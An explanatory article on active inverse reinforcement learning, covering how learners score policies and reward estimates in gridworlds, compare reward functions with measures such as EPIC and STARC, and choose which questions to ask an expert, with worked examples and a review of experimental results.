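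The length of demonstrations also matters. In the 2013 study, each demonstration lasted eight steps on a 32×32 grid with rewarding regions in two opposite corners, so an expert who started near the middle might not reach either one. The learner received between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations.

Length also matters when deciding how to measure the expert's time. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared whole demonstrations, averaging 8.8 steps, with answers about single states. One demonstration was more useful than one answer, but less useful than a set of separately chosen answers equal in number to the demonstration's steps. Which type of query does better therefore depends on whether the graph counts queries or actions.

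The last choice is how many random worlds to use. Each has a *seed*, a number that fixes all the random draws, such as the rewards and the terminal cells. The studies above typically use 10 to 16 seeds. It is good practice to test every method on the same worlds, so that none scores higher just because its worlds were easier.

### Scoring the policy

The most common score is regret, which some papers call *expected value difference*:

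$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0)\big]$$

*V\**(*s*₀) is the expected total true reward from starting cell *s*₀ under the optimal policy, and *V*^π(*s*₀) is the same quantity under the apprentice's policy π. The average is over starting cells. Abbeel and Ng give a reason to score the policy instead of the reward estimate. Their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never recover the expert's reward function.

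In the eight-cell world, a learner with a larger reward error can have lower regret. Suppose the true reward for mud is −40, and one learner estimates −90 while another estimates −15. The first estimate is off by 50 and the second by 25. An agent should avoid the mud whenever its reward is below −17.9, so the first learner takes the top row, the optimal route, and has zero regret. The second walks through the mud and has a regret of 22.1.

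That zero applies only to this grid. If a wall lengthened the detour from five moves to eleven, the best route would be through the mud, for a total of 40.1. The learner with the estimate of −90 would still go around and earn 28.4, a regret of 11.7. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler case. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner ranks C above B. It chooses correctly while A is available, but once A is unavailable it chooses C, the worst option.

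Averaging regret over different worlds requires a common scale. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing regret by the optimal value, which turns the loss of 22.1 into 36%. This fails if the optimal value is close to zero or negative, as it can be when rewards are random. Bajgar and colleagues instead divided the regret in each random world by the average regret of all the methods over the first 32 queries in that world. The drawback is that adding a poor method to the comparison can change how much each world counts toward the average.

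An average can also hide a disaster in one corner of the grid. *Worst-case regret* takes the largest loss over all starting cells:

$$\max_{s}\big[V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

It is a strict standard, since one rarely visited cell can determine the whole score.

Both formulas require the true reward. A learner that doesn't have it can estimate its risk by sampling many reward functions from the posterior and computing its policy's regret under each. A high percentile of these regrets, such as the 95th, is the *value at risk*. Under the uniform prior on mud from −100 to 0, the top row has an expected regret of 1.6 but a 95% value at risk of 12.9. The same estimate can be made for a human expert, but its accuracy depends on the posterior.

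### Scoring what the learner believes

The usual measure of remaining uncertainty is the *entropy* of the posterior:

$$H = -\int p(r \mid D)\,\log p(r \mid D)\,dr$$

The more spread out the posterior is, the higher its entropy. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and halving the range of a uniform posterior removes one bit. In the eight-cell world, seeing an infallible expert take the top row removes only about 0.3 bits, although it reduces regret from the start cell to zero.

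Entropy measures how confident the learner is, not whether it is right. Suppose the true reward is −40, but the expert carelessly walks through the mud and the learner assumes that experts never err. The learner concludes that the reward is between −17.9 and 0. Entropy falls by about 2.5 bits, which looks like an excellent result, but the learner has ruled out the true reward.

Entropy is also hard to estimate from samples when there are many unknowns. Bajgar and colleagues normally used a method based on the distances between neighbouring samples, but it worked poorly with the 100 unknowns of the 10×10 grid. For that grid, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, and reported its entropy instead. This estimate could be misleading if the real posterior has several peaks.

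The *log-probability of the true reward* does penalise confident mistakes:

$$\log p(r_{\text{true}} \mid D)$$

A higher log-probability is better. With the careless expert, the score would be minus infinity because the learner gives the truth a probability of zero. Bajgar and colleagues point out that minimising entropy is equivalent to maximising this score in expectation. This relies on the learner's prior and its model of the expert being correct, so a gap between the two scores over many worlds is a sign that the prior or the expert model is wrong. However, one world with a very low log-probability can dominate the average, and samples give only a rough estimate of the density at a single point.

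*Calibration* compares stated confidence with results. In each of *N* worlds, the learner gives a range *C* that should contain the true reward with probability *q*. The experimenter then counts how often it does:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{true},i} \in C_i\big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 if it is false. Coverage should be close to *q*, and much lower coverage means the learner is overconfident. Sixteen worlds are too few for a precise test. If 90% ranges contain the truth in 12 of 16 worlds, the shortfall could easily be chance. A learner can also be well calibrated without being useful. Before seeing any data, it could give a range of −95 to −5 for the mud reward and be right 90% of the time.

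In a related check on a simulated table-setting task, Brown and colleagues compared the learner's 95% bound on its placement error with the actual worst error. The bound stayed above the error and tightened as the learner received more demonstrations. This comparison would catch overconfidence but not excessive caution. Bajgar and colleagues tried variational inference, a faster way to approximate the posterior, but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing queries, so they used slower sampling methods instead.

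### Distances between reward functions

Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one would avoid planning altogether. However, the sum of squared differences between the two functions does not work as a score, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes the sum enormous without changing which policies are better. The sum also stays close to zero when the rewards are tiny and their signs are reversed, even though this turns the best policy into the worst.

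Another harmless change is *potential shaping*. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in one cell and 0 in the others. The agent gains 9 when it enters that cell and loses 10 when it leaves. If it leaves on the next step, the loss is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain.

Gleave and colleagues designed *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both kinds of change. It first converts each reward function *R* to a standard form that removes shaping:

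$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over many transitions, which removes differences of scale, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

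Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret of the learned reward's optimal policy is at most a certain multiple of this distance. Under their formula, this multiple can reach 400,000 times a measure of the size of the rewards for a 25-cell grid with four actions, γ = 0.9 and all transitions weighted equally. A large distance also does not imply high regret. In the mud example, if every cell counts equally and the reward depends only on the cell entered, the harmless estimate of −90 has an EPIC distance of 0.16 from the truth and the harmful estimate of −15 has a distance of 0.11, so EPIC ranks the two in the wrong order for this grid.

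One reason is that EPIC ignores the dynamics. It draws *S* and *S*′ independently, so most of the transitions it considers on a grid are impossible jumps between distant cells. Gleave and colleagues chose this because a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. But according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC then evaluates a learned reward on inputs unlike its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. That paper introduced *DARD* (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses the environment's dynamics to choose the transitions used to standardise rewards, but it did not derive a bound on regret.

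*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), by Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances between reward functions with stronger guarantees. One member replaces each reward with the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than following some fixed policy, then rescales the results and measures the distance between them. STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, the largest loss of true reward that could result from any policy change that looks like an improvement under the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, so a distance computed for one gridworld may not hold if its walls move.

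Skalse and colleagues report that STARC distances can track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC and DARD. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls the advantage of the best-performing versions marginal.

Results outside gridworlds also suggest caution about relying on EPIC distance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares designed rewards with the reference rewards for two sets of simulated robot tasks. The correlation between EPIC distance and the ranking of benchmark scores was −0.08 on one set and +0.08 on the other, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. A small distance can guarantee good behaviour from a perfect planner, but these policies were trained by reinforcement learning, which may learn just as easily from a reward unlike the reference.

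## How does a learner decide what to ask the expert?

A learner doesn't know the true reward, so it can't compute its own regret. Most query rules use the posterior to estimate something the experimenter could measure directly, such as how much the apprentice might lose or how much an answer would narrow the range of possible rewards.

### The query loop

Lopes and colleagues set out the procedure in 2009, and later methods mostly keep its shape:

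1. Sample a set of reward functions from the posterior.
2. Use the samples to score every possible query.
3. Ask the expert the query with the highest score.
4. Add the answer to the data and sample from the updated posterior.
5. Stop if the budget has run out or the apprentice seems good enough. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In the eight-cell world, the learner might begin with 1,000 values of *m*, the reward for mud, drawn evenly between −100 and 0. Each value determines a set of Q-values, which determine what the expert would do in each cell. At the start cell, the expert would choose "right" under about 180 of the samples and "up" under the other 820. If the expert never errs, its answer would eliminate one of these groups.

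The loop is *myopic*, meaning it looks for the best next question without considering later ones. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain that finding the best set of questions is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. They cite results showing that the myopic approach can be nearly optimal.

The rules below differ only in step 2, and nearly all need samples of Q-values or of the expert's action probabilities. Some fast methods for approximating the posterior produce only rewards, so most of these rules can't use their output directly. Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 method infers Q-values first, which lets the rules run outside small grids.

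### Policy entropy

A posterior over reward functions measures the learner's overall uncertainty but doesn't identify which cell to ask about. Uncertainty about the reward may be irrelevant in a particular cell. Lopes and colleagues give the extreme case of a state with only one available action, where every reward function leads to the same behaviour. They therefore measure uncertainty about the expert's policy in each state.

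For each sampled reward function, the learner computes the probability that the expert would take action *a* in state *s*. It sorts these probabilities into *K* equal bins between 0 and 1. If μ(*k*) is the share of samples that fall in bin *k*, the score is the entropy of the shares, averaged over actions:

$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k} \mu_{sa}(k)\,\log \mu_{sa}(k)$$

Here |*A*| is the number of actions. The score is zero if all the samples agree on how the expert would behave, and high if they spread over many bins.

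Bajgar and colleagues object that a learner can be unsure of the expert's exact probabilities while knowing which action is best. Their 2025 counterexample has two states with two actions each, and an expert with β = 2. In the "settled" state, one action gives a reward of 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other gives 1, so the learner should take the first action whichever number is right. In the "open" state, each action independently gives 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.9, so the learner doesn't know which action is better, or whether they are equal.

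In the settled state, the expert takes the better action with probability 0.99966 if its reward is 5 and 0.99999 if its reward is 7. These are two different policies with equal probability, so the policy entropy is 1 bit. In the open state, the expert's policy is an even split with probability 0.82, because the rewards are equal. It favours one action with probability 0.09 and the other with probability 0.09. The entropy is

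−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 2 × 0.09 log₂ 0.09 = 0.860 bits.

The learner therefore asks about the settled state, where no answer could improve the apprentice.

However, this calculation treats 0.99966 and 0.99999 as different outcomes, while Lopes and colleagues' method would normally put them in the same bin. With 10 bins, both fall between 0.9 and 1, so the settled state scores zero and the learner asks about the open state. Separating the two probabilities takes about 3,000 bins. Bajgar and colleagues used 10 in their own experiments, so their counterexample could not have arisen there.

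The objection still holds if the expert is less reliable. Suppose that *m* in the eight-cell world is either −20 or −90, with equal probability, and that β = 0.1. The top row is the best route in both cases. But an expert choosing between "up" and "right" at the start would walk into the mud 45% of the time if *m* is −20 and less than 0.1% if it is −90. Even with only ten bins, those probabilities fall into different bins, so the start cell scores a full bit although the apprentice already knows what to do there.

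In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) describe a version of the rule that avoids both problems. It computes the same score from the optimal policy under each sampled reward, with ties split evenly, instead of from the noisy expert's probabilities. The optimal action in the settled state and at the start cell never changes, so both score zero with any number of bins. Cohn and colleagues point out that policy entropy still ignores how likely the agent is to reach a state and how bad a mistake there would be.

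### Expected gain in value

Cohn and colleagues' own rule estimates how much better the apprentice would do after hearing the answer. If the expert would answer *a* when asked about state *s*, let π*ₐ* be the best policy given that answer, let π be the current policy, and let *r̄ₐ* be the average reward function in the updated posterior. The expected gain is

$$\text{Gain}(s) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid s, D)\,\big[V_{\bar r_a}(\pi_a) - V_{\bar r_a}(\pi)\big]$$

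where *V* is the expected total reward from the agent's current state. The average reward is enough for this calculation, as Ramachandran and Amir proved.

In the earlier start cell example, *m* is uniform between −100 and 0, and the expert never errs. If the answer is "up", the apprentice keeps to the top row and gains nothing. If it is "right", which has a probability of 18%, *m* must lie between −17.9 and 0. Its mean is then about −9, and switching to the direct route gains about 9 on average. The expected gain from asking is therefore 0.18 × 9, or about 1.6, which equals the apprentice's entire expected regret before asking.

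No other rule can do better than expected gain for a single question, because expected gain is what the learner is trying to maximise. But it is slow to compute, since the learner has to update its posterior and plan again for each candidate state and each possible answer. On a grid of 100 cells with five actions, that means solving 500 planning problems to choose one question. Cohn and colleagues' implementation of policy entropy scored a query about 200 times faster. They suggest using policy entropy to pick a shortlist and expected gain to choose from it.

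The rule can also undervalue a question that would help only in combination with others. At the two-way junction, where β = 2 and going towards the prize is worth 1 more than going away, one "left" from the expert raises the learner's belief that the prize is on the left to 0.88. A second "left" would not change what the apprentice does, and a "right" would bring the belief back to 0.5, where going left is still as good as going right. Neither answer improves the policy, so the expected gain is zero, even though the apprentice has a 12% chance of being wrong and two more questions could change its choice.

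### Value at risk

Brown and colleagues wanted a robot to ask for help where it might fail badly. Their rule, *ActiveVaR*, scores a state by a high percentile of the apprentice's regret from there:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(s) = \min\{z : P(V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le z \mid D) \ge \alpha\}$$

For each state, the learner finds this percentile by sorting a policy's regrets under the sampled reward functions. The policy is the optimal one for the most probable reward function. The calculation doesn't require hypothetical answers from the expert or further posterior updates, and much of it reuses Q-values from the sampling step.

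An example from Brown and colleagues shows how ActiveVaR differs from policy entropy. Their grid has four kinds of terrain with unknown rewards, and the learner has seen one demonstration. Both rules first select the same cell in the bottom right. Policy entropy then selects another cell beside the blue terrain, while ActiveVaR selects one beside the yellow terrain. An agent starting on the right-hand side can't avoid blue, so knowing more about it would not change the agent's route.

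Like any percentile, value at risk can miss rare disasters. A 4% chance of disaster has no effect on a 95% value at risk, however bad the disaster is. Bajgar and colleagues identify a second weakness, that regret from a state includes reward lost through later mistakes. In their example, an agent passes through an entry state and then an exit state. In the entry state, one action gives +2 and the other −2, and both lead to the exit state. In the exit state, one action gives +10 and the other −10, and both end the episode. The learner knows the possible rewards in each state but not which action earns which.

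With γ = 0.9, a learner that chooses wrongly at the exit loses 20. A learner that starts at the entry and chooses wrongly in both states loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. This has a probability of one in four, which is more than 10%, so the 90% value at risk is 22 at the entry. It is 20 at the exit, so the learner asks about the entry. But if the two states are equally likely starting points and the expert is reliable, that answer lowers expected regret only from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking about the exit would lower it to 1.

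(Bajgar and colleagues print scores half as large, because they compare the best return with the apprentice's average return, and an initial expected regret of 15, which is an arithmetic slip. Their conclusion stands, and the entry scores higher whenever γ is above 0.8.)

To fix this, they suggest scoring each state by its *immediate regret*, the loss from one wrong action followed by perfect play. This is 4 at the entry and 20 at the exit, so the learner would ask about the exit, which is the better question. The example also depends on the learner asking for single actions. If the expert gave a whole demonstration, starting at the entry would be the right choice, because the expert would pass through both states and show what to do in each.

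### Action entropy and the jail

In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a rule for choosing where a whole demonstration should start. The learner averages its samples to predict the expert's next action in each state, takes the entropy of that prediction, and adds up the entropies along the path it expects the expert to follow:

$$\text{Score}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H\big(a \mid s_t, D\big)\Big]$$

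Here τ is a predicted demonstration starting from *s*₀. This *action entropy* measures uncertainty about what the expert will do next, whereas policy entropy measures uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities. If the expert is known to choose between two actions by tossing a fair coin, the policy entropy is zero and the action entropy is 1 bit.

*Expected information gain* (EIG) removes the part of the uncertainty that comes from the coin. It is defined as the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over rewards, but Houlsby and colleagues show that the same number can be computed from the answers:

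$$\text{EIG}(s) = H[y \mid s, D] - \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\big[H[y \mid s, r]\big]$$

The answer *y* may be a single action or a whole demonstration. The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer, which for a single action is the action entropy. The second is the entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward function. A question scores highly when its answer is nearly certain under each sampled reward function but differs between them. This form is much easier to compute, because the learner doesn't have to update its posterior for every possible answer or estimate an entropy over reward functions with many unknowns.

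Suppose the learner can ask about either the junction or a "jail", a cell where both actions leave the agent in place. At the junction, an expert with β = 2 goes towards the prize with probability 0.88. The entropy of that choice is 0.53 bits, no matter how much the learner knows.

Before any answers, the learner considers "left" and "right" equally likely at the junction. Action entropy is 1 bit, and EIG is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. After one "left", the learner believes with probability 0.88 that the prize is on the left, so it predicts another "left" with probability

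0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79.

The entropy of that prediction is 0.74 bits, and EIG is 0.74 − 0.53 = 0.21 bits. In the jail, both actions always have the same value, so the expert chooses each with probability 0.5 under every reward function. The action entropy is 1 bit and would still be 1 bit if the learner knew the reward function, so EIG is zero.

The learner using action entropy now compares 0.74 with 1 and asks about the jail. The answer tells it nothing, so the posterior stays the same and the scores stay the same. It asks about the jail again, and goes on doing so forever. The other rules give the jail a score of zero:

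| Score | Junction, no answers | Junction, one "left" | Junction, two "lefts" | Jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| EIG (bits) | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Policy entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Expected gain (reward) | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% value at risk (reward) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bajgar and colleagues' jail is worse than this one because its five equivalent actions give it an action entropy of 2.32 bits, the highest that five actions allow. Summing entropy along the demonstration makes the problem worse, because the expert never leaves the jail and each step adds another 2.32 bits. In their 2024 workshop paper and their 2025 experiments, the learner using this rule chose the jail every time. The same thing happens without a trap in any grid that has a terminal state, where actions have no effect, if the learner may ask for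 single actions there.

Houlsby and colleagues described this fault in classification long before 2023. A learner that seeks out unpredictable labels keeps returning to examples whose labels are simply noisy. They trace the method to regression problems in which the noise is the same everywhere, so the second term of EIG is constant and dropping it does no harm. The term is not constant for a Boltzmann-rational expert, who is nearly predictable where one action is much better than the rest and random where the actions are equally good.

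### Information about the reward or about mistakes

EIG can measure information about anything the learner is unsure of, so someone has to decide what that should be. *Reward-EIG*, from Bajgar and colleagues' 2025 paper, measures information about the whole reward function. When the expert gives full demonstrations, listing every possible answer is impractical, so the learner estimates the score by simulation, as follows:

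1. Draw a reward function from the posterior and simulate a demonstration by an expert with that reward.
2. Compute the probability of that demonstration under the reward function that produced it, and its average probability under all the sampled reward functions.
3. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and average the result over many simulations.

The estimate is high when knowing the reward makes the demonstration much easier to predict. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of sampled reward functions, because each one is included in the average. With 100 samples the limit is 6.6 bits, which could hide differences between very informative starting cells. The simulations also take a lot of computation, so the 2024 paper runs more of them for starting cells that look promising or whose scores are still uncertain.

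A learner using Reward-EIG may ask questions that are useless to the apprentice. When *m* is either −20 or −90 and β = 0.1, the start cell has a Reward-EIG of about 0.27 bits, because the frequency of the expert's mistakes reveals how bad the mud is. Asking about this cell is useful for studying the expert's preferences but wastes time if the only aim is for the agent to reach the goal. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about machine learning in general. Information about a model's parameters may barely improve its predictions, so when prediction is the goal, the learner has to specify which inputs it will need to make predictions for.

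Bajgar and colleagues first considered scoring a question by how much information it gives about the apprentice's regret, but found a simple case where this fails. One action gives 0. Of two others, one gives +50 and the other −100, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The apprentice takes 0, since guessing between the other two gives −25 on average. Its regret is 50 in either case, so asking which action is better gives no information about regret and scores zero, even though a reliable answer would raise the apprentice's return by 50.

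*PAC-EIG* gets round this by comparing the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. PAC stands for *probably approximately correct*, which here means that the apprentice's regret is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For every state *s* and alternative action *a*, the learner sorts the immediate regret into three classes:

$$E_{s,a} = \begin{cases}\text{correct} & \text{if the regret is } 0\\ \text{approximately correct} & \text{if it is between } 0 \text{ and } (1-\gamma)\varepsilon\\ \text{not correct} & \text{if it is } (1-\gamma)\varepsilon \text{ or more}\end{cases}$$

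The score is the expected information that a demonstration gives about all these classes together. It includes the factor 1 − γ because small losses add up. With γ = 0.9, an agent that loses 0.1 at every step loses a discounted total of 1. In the example with +50 and −100, the learner doesn't know which alternative is 50 better than playing safe, so the question scores well. In the example where the mud's reward is −20 or −90, "up" is correct either way, so the question scores zero.

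PAC-EIG gives a mistake in a remote corner the same weight as one beside the start. A weighted form multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the apprentice's expected discounted number of visits to that state, which corresponds more closely to overall regret. The weighted form did well on the grid with only two starting cells.

The rule comes with a proof that the apprentice will eventually meet the PAC standard. Until then, there is at least one state where its action has a probability of at least δ/|*S*| of being significantly wrong, where |*S*| is the number of states. That action also has a reasonable chance of being right, because the apprentice always takes the action most likely to be optimal. A Boltzmann-rational expert behaves differently in the two cases, so asking about that state must provide some minimum amount of information. The learner starts with a finite amount of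 uncertainty, so only a finite number of these queries are possible before the apprentice meets the standard.

"Eventually" may be a long time. The bound on the expected number of questions is

$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

For a grid with eight states and four actions, with β = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 440 million. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that it is tight, and nobody could use it to plan an experiment. Its value is qualitative, since a learner using action entropy has no such guarantee.

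### When to stop asking

Lopes and colleagues' procedure has no stopping rule, so in practice the experimenter sets the number of questions. Expected gain suggests a natural rule because it is measured in units of reward. The learner should not ask a question if the burden on the expert outweighs the expected gain. But judging one question at a time is risky. At the junction, the expected gain falls to zero after a single answer, so the learner would stop with a 12% chance of heading the wrong way.

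Brown and colleagues stop when the largest value at risk over all states falls below a chosen threshold. At the junction, with a threshold below 1, this happens after two matching answers, when the chance of error is under 2%. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea into a test of whether a robot has seen enough:

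$$P\big(\text{regret}(\pi) \le \varepsilon \mid D\big) \ge \alpha$$

They divide regret by the difference in value between the optimal policy and one that acts at random, so a threshold of ε = 0.1 means the apprentice loses at most a tenth of what random behaviour would lose. Unlike dividing by the optimal value, this still works when the optimal value is zero or negative.

A finite set of samples may underestimate the risk, so Trinh and colleagues add a safety margin. Each sampled regret has a probability α of falling below the true value at risk, so the learner can use the binomial distribution to calculate how far up the sorted list it must go to be 95% sure of having passed that value. With 100 samples and α = 0.95, it must use the 99th smallest regret instead of the 95th. With fewer than 59 samples at the same α, even the largest regret doesn't give 95% confidence. The calculation assumes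 independent samples, but the usual sampling methods produce neighbouring samples that resemble each other, so the real margin is somewhat smaller.

Earlier guarantees required far more demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues calculated that, on the same set of gridworlds, a bound from Abbeel and Ng would require 64,963 demonstrations to guarantee a normalised regret of 0.5, and about 1.6 million for 0.1. The bound holds without a posterior, but no human teacher could provide that many demonstrations.

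Trinh and colleagues also compared their regret test with two simpler tests. In the first, the learner stops when its policy has not changed for several demonstrations, but this may only mean that the demonstrations were repetitive. In grid and driving simulations, this test often led to wrong decisions about whether the learner was good enough. In the second, the learner holds back some demonstrations and stops when its policy matches them. This was about as accurate as the regret test but took more demonstrations. Choosing states by value at risk instead of at random reduced the number of states the regret test needed by a further 13%.

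Trinh and colleagues then tried the three tests with 11 people, who chose their own demonstrations. On the gridworld, the regret test stopped after people had demonstrated 22% of the states, compared with 45% for the unchanged-policy test and 64% for the test using held-back demonstrations. People also rated the regret test's policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The regret test needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, and the researchers suspect that people picked more informative examples than a random draw would. If so, comparisons with random queries overstate how many demonstrations active querying would save a teacher who chooses examples thoughtfully.

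All these estimates depend on the learner's model of the expert. If a careless expert walks through mud with a reward of −40, a learner that assumes experts never err keeps only samples under which the direct route is best. It then estimates a value at risk of zero and stops after one question, although its real regret is 22.1. A learner that allows for mistakes is safer. In Trinh and colleagues' simulations, the regret test wrongly indicated success less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. They suggest estimating each person's reliability before the demonstrations begin and setting β to match.

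## What have grid experiments shown about active querying?

Active querying saves the expert a lot of time on some grids and almost none on others. The first experiments, in 2009, included a case of each. Lopes and colleagues began with a toy problem of 21 positions in a row, numbered from −1 to 1, with the reward highest at an unknown point. The learner first saw the expert move right from the three leftmost positions and left from the three rightmost, so the peak could be almost anywhere in between. It then asked about positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in on the true peak at 0.15. The learner did roughly a binary search without being programmed to, because the candidate reward functions disagree most about the middle of the remaining interval, which makes policy entropy highest there.

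### When one answer tells the learner about other cells

Policy entropy also worked well on a 15×15 grid with one goal in an unknown cell. If a reliable expert moves up, the goal can't be in the same row or any row below, so one answer can eliminate half the grid. Over 50 trials, the learner reached the same error with about a third as many answers as it needed with random questions. Later successes are of a similar size. Brown and colleagues' best case was a factor of 3.45, and Villin and colleagues report up to five times fewer demonstrations when the learner chooses the dynamics.

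Lopes and colleagues then gave every cell of a 10×10 grid its own unknown reward between 0 and 1. Over another 50 trials, active querying had no apparent advantage over random questions. They attribute this to a prior that treated the cells as unrelated and to rewards flexible enough to make any policy optimal. With four actions and 100 cells, there are about 10⁶⁰ policies. If the expert's action in one cell doesn't help predict the action in another, the learner has to ask about almost every cell, and the order of the questions hardly matters.

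Later results suggest that this explanation goes too far. In their 2024 workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues also gave each cell an independent reward, on a 7×7 grid, and there EIG did beat random questions. Independent rewards don't make the expert's actions independent. A very good cell attracts the expert from all around, so an answer several steps away is evidence about it. Lopes and colleagues' learner may also have had too crude a picture of its own uncertainty, since it used only 40 sampled reward functions, all close to a single best guess. (It used just 15 on the 15×15 grid, but there it only had to find one goal.)

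Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built more structure into the problem by giving the learner a list of 500 candidate reward functions that included the true one. In each state, the learner scores an action by adding up the current probabilities of the candidates that make it optimal. It then asks about the state where the top score is lowest. The simulated expert gave an optimal action 90% of the time, and they ran 200 trials of 100 questions in each world.

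In two experiments by Melo and Lopes, a learner had to identify the right reward function among 500 candidates. It needed around 10 questions in a driving simulation with 16,875 states, but around 20 on a 30×30 grid divided into nine rooms, some of them traps, even though the grid had far fewer states. If each answer eliminated three-quarters of the remaining candidates, five answers would be enough, regardless of the number of states. Melo and Lopes suspect that the grid was harder because its only reward was at the goal. They had made the other candidates similarly sparse, so many of them probably led to the same behaviour over large areas.

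The learner needed few questions, but the true reward was always on the list, which nobody could ensure with a human expert. When the learner asked about actions, Melo and Lopes compared their rule only with other active rules, so those results don't show how many fewer questions it needed than random querying would. They did test random questions in a side experiment on a 19×10 grid, where the learner asked about a cell's reward instead of an action. When only the goal had a reward, both methods did poorly, though active querying did somewhat better. When they used potential shaping to spread information about the goal across the grid, the learner found the answer extremely quickly even with random questions.

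### When the agent visits only part of the grid

A learner can also save questions by ignoring cells that don't affect the agent's return. Cohn and colleagues tested this on a 21×21 "puddle world". It has two centres of reward, each good or bad, with an influence that fades with distance. There may be a goal and a puddle, two goals or two puddles, which gives 2,500 possible reward functions. The agent always started in the same cell, and the learner could ask up to five questions, which the expert answered without error. They repeated the experiment with four discount factors:

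| Discount factor | Share of value left 20 steps away | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost none | Expected gain was best throughout. Policy entropy did about as well as random questions. |
| 0.9 | 12% | Expected gain was ahead of policy entropy on questions two to four. |
| 0.99 | 82% | The gap shrank, and policy entropy was ahead on questions four and five. |
| 0.999 | 98% | Expected gain was ahead again. |

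With a discount factor of 0.2, only the cells close to the start matter, but policy entropy selects queries about any cell where the best action is uncertain. At 0.999, the agent collects so much reward by staying near the goal that touching the puddle on the way reduces its total reward only slightly. Queries chosen by expected gain were therefore concentrated around the goal, while those chosen by policy entropy were not. At 0.99, expected gain had less to exploit. It also evaluates only the next query, so a different sequence of queries can do better overall.

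The same pattern appeared 14 years later, when Bajgar and colleagues compared six query rules, including random choice. They used three types of grid, with 16 seeds for each, and the learner started without demonstrations. On the 10×10 grid with two starting cells, where each answer was a single action, the weighted form of PAC-EIG had reached zero regret by the 50th question. By then, the learner's posterior probability of a regret above 0.1 was at most 10%.

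The other rules had higher regret, although ActiveVaR was competitive with Reward-EIG at narrowing the posterior over rewards. Bajgar and colleagues left the unweighted form of PAC-EIG off their graphs for readability but say it performed about as well as those two.

On the 8×8 grid, where every cell was equally likely to be the start, the advantage disappeared. ActiveVaR roughly matched the new rules, while policy entropy and action entropy did worse. Reward-EIG, designed for learning the reward, and the PAC rule, designed for acting well, performed similarly on both measures.

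On the first grid, the questions that best teach the rewards differ from those that best improve the policy, because a mistake loses more reward in a cell that the apprentice visits often. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted visits to all cells add up to at most 10. With only two starting cells, most of those visits go to a few cells along the apprentice's routes, and a mistake elsewhere loses little or no reward. Reward-EIG still counts information about all 100 rewards. With uniform starts on an 8×8 grid, the expected number of visits to each cell is at least 1/64, so a mistake in any cell loses some reward. The learner then has to understand most of the grid to act well, and the questions that teach it the rewards are largely the ones that improve its policy.

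This also helps explain ActiveVaR's results. ActiveVaR scores each cell by the possible regret of an agent starting there, even if no agent ever starts there. This was sensible on the 8×8 grid, but on the 10×10 grid it was wrong for 98 of the 100 cells.

### The rule that kept asking about the jail

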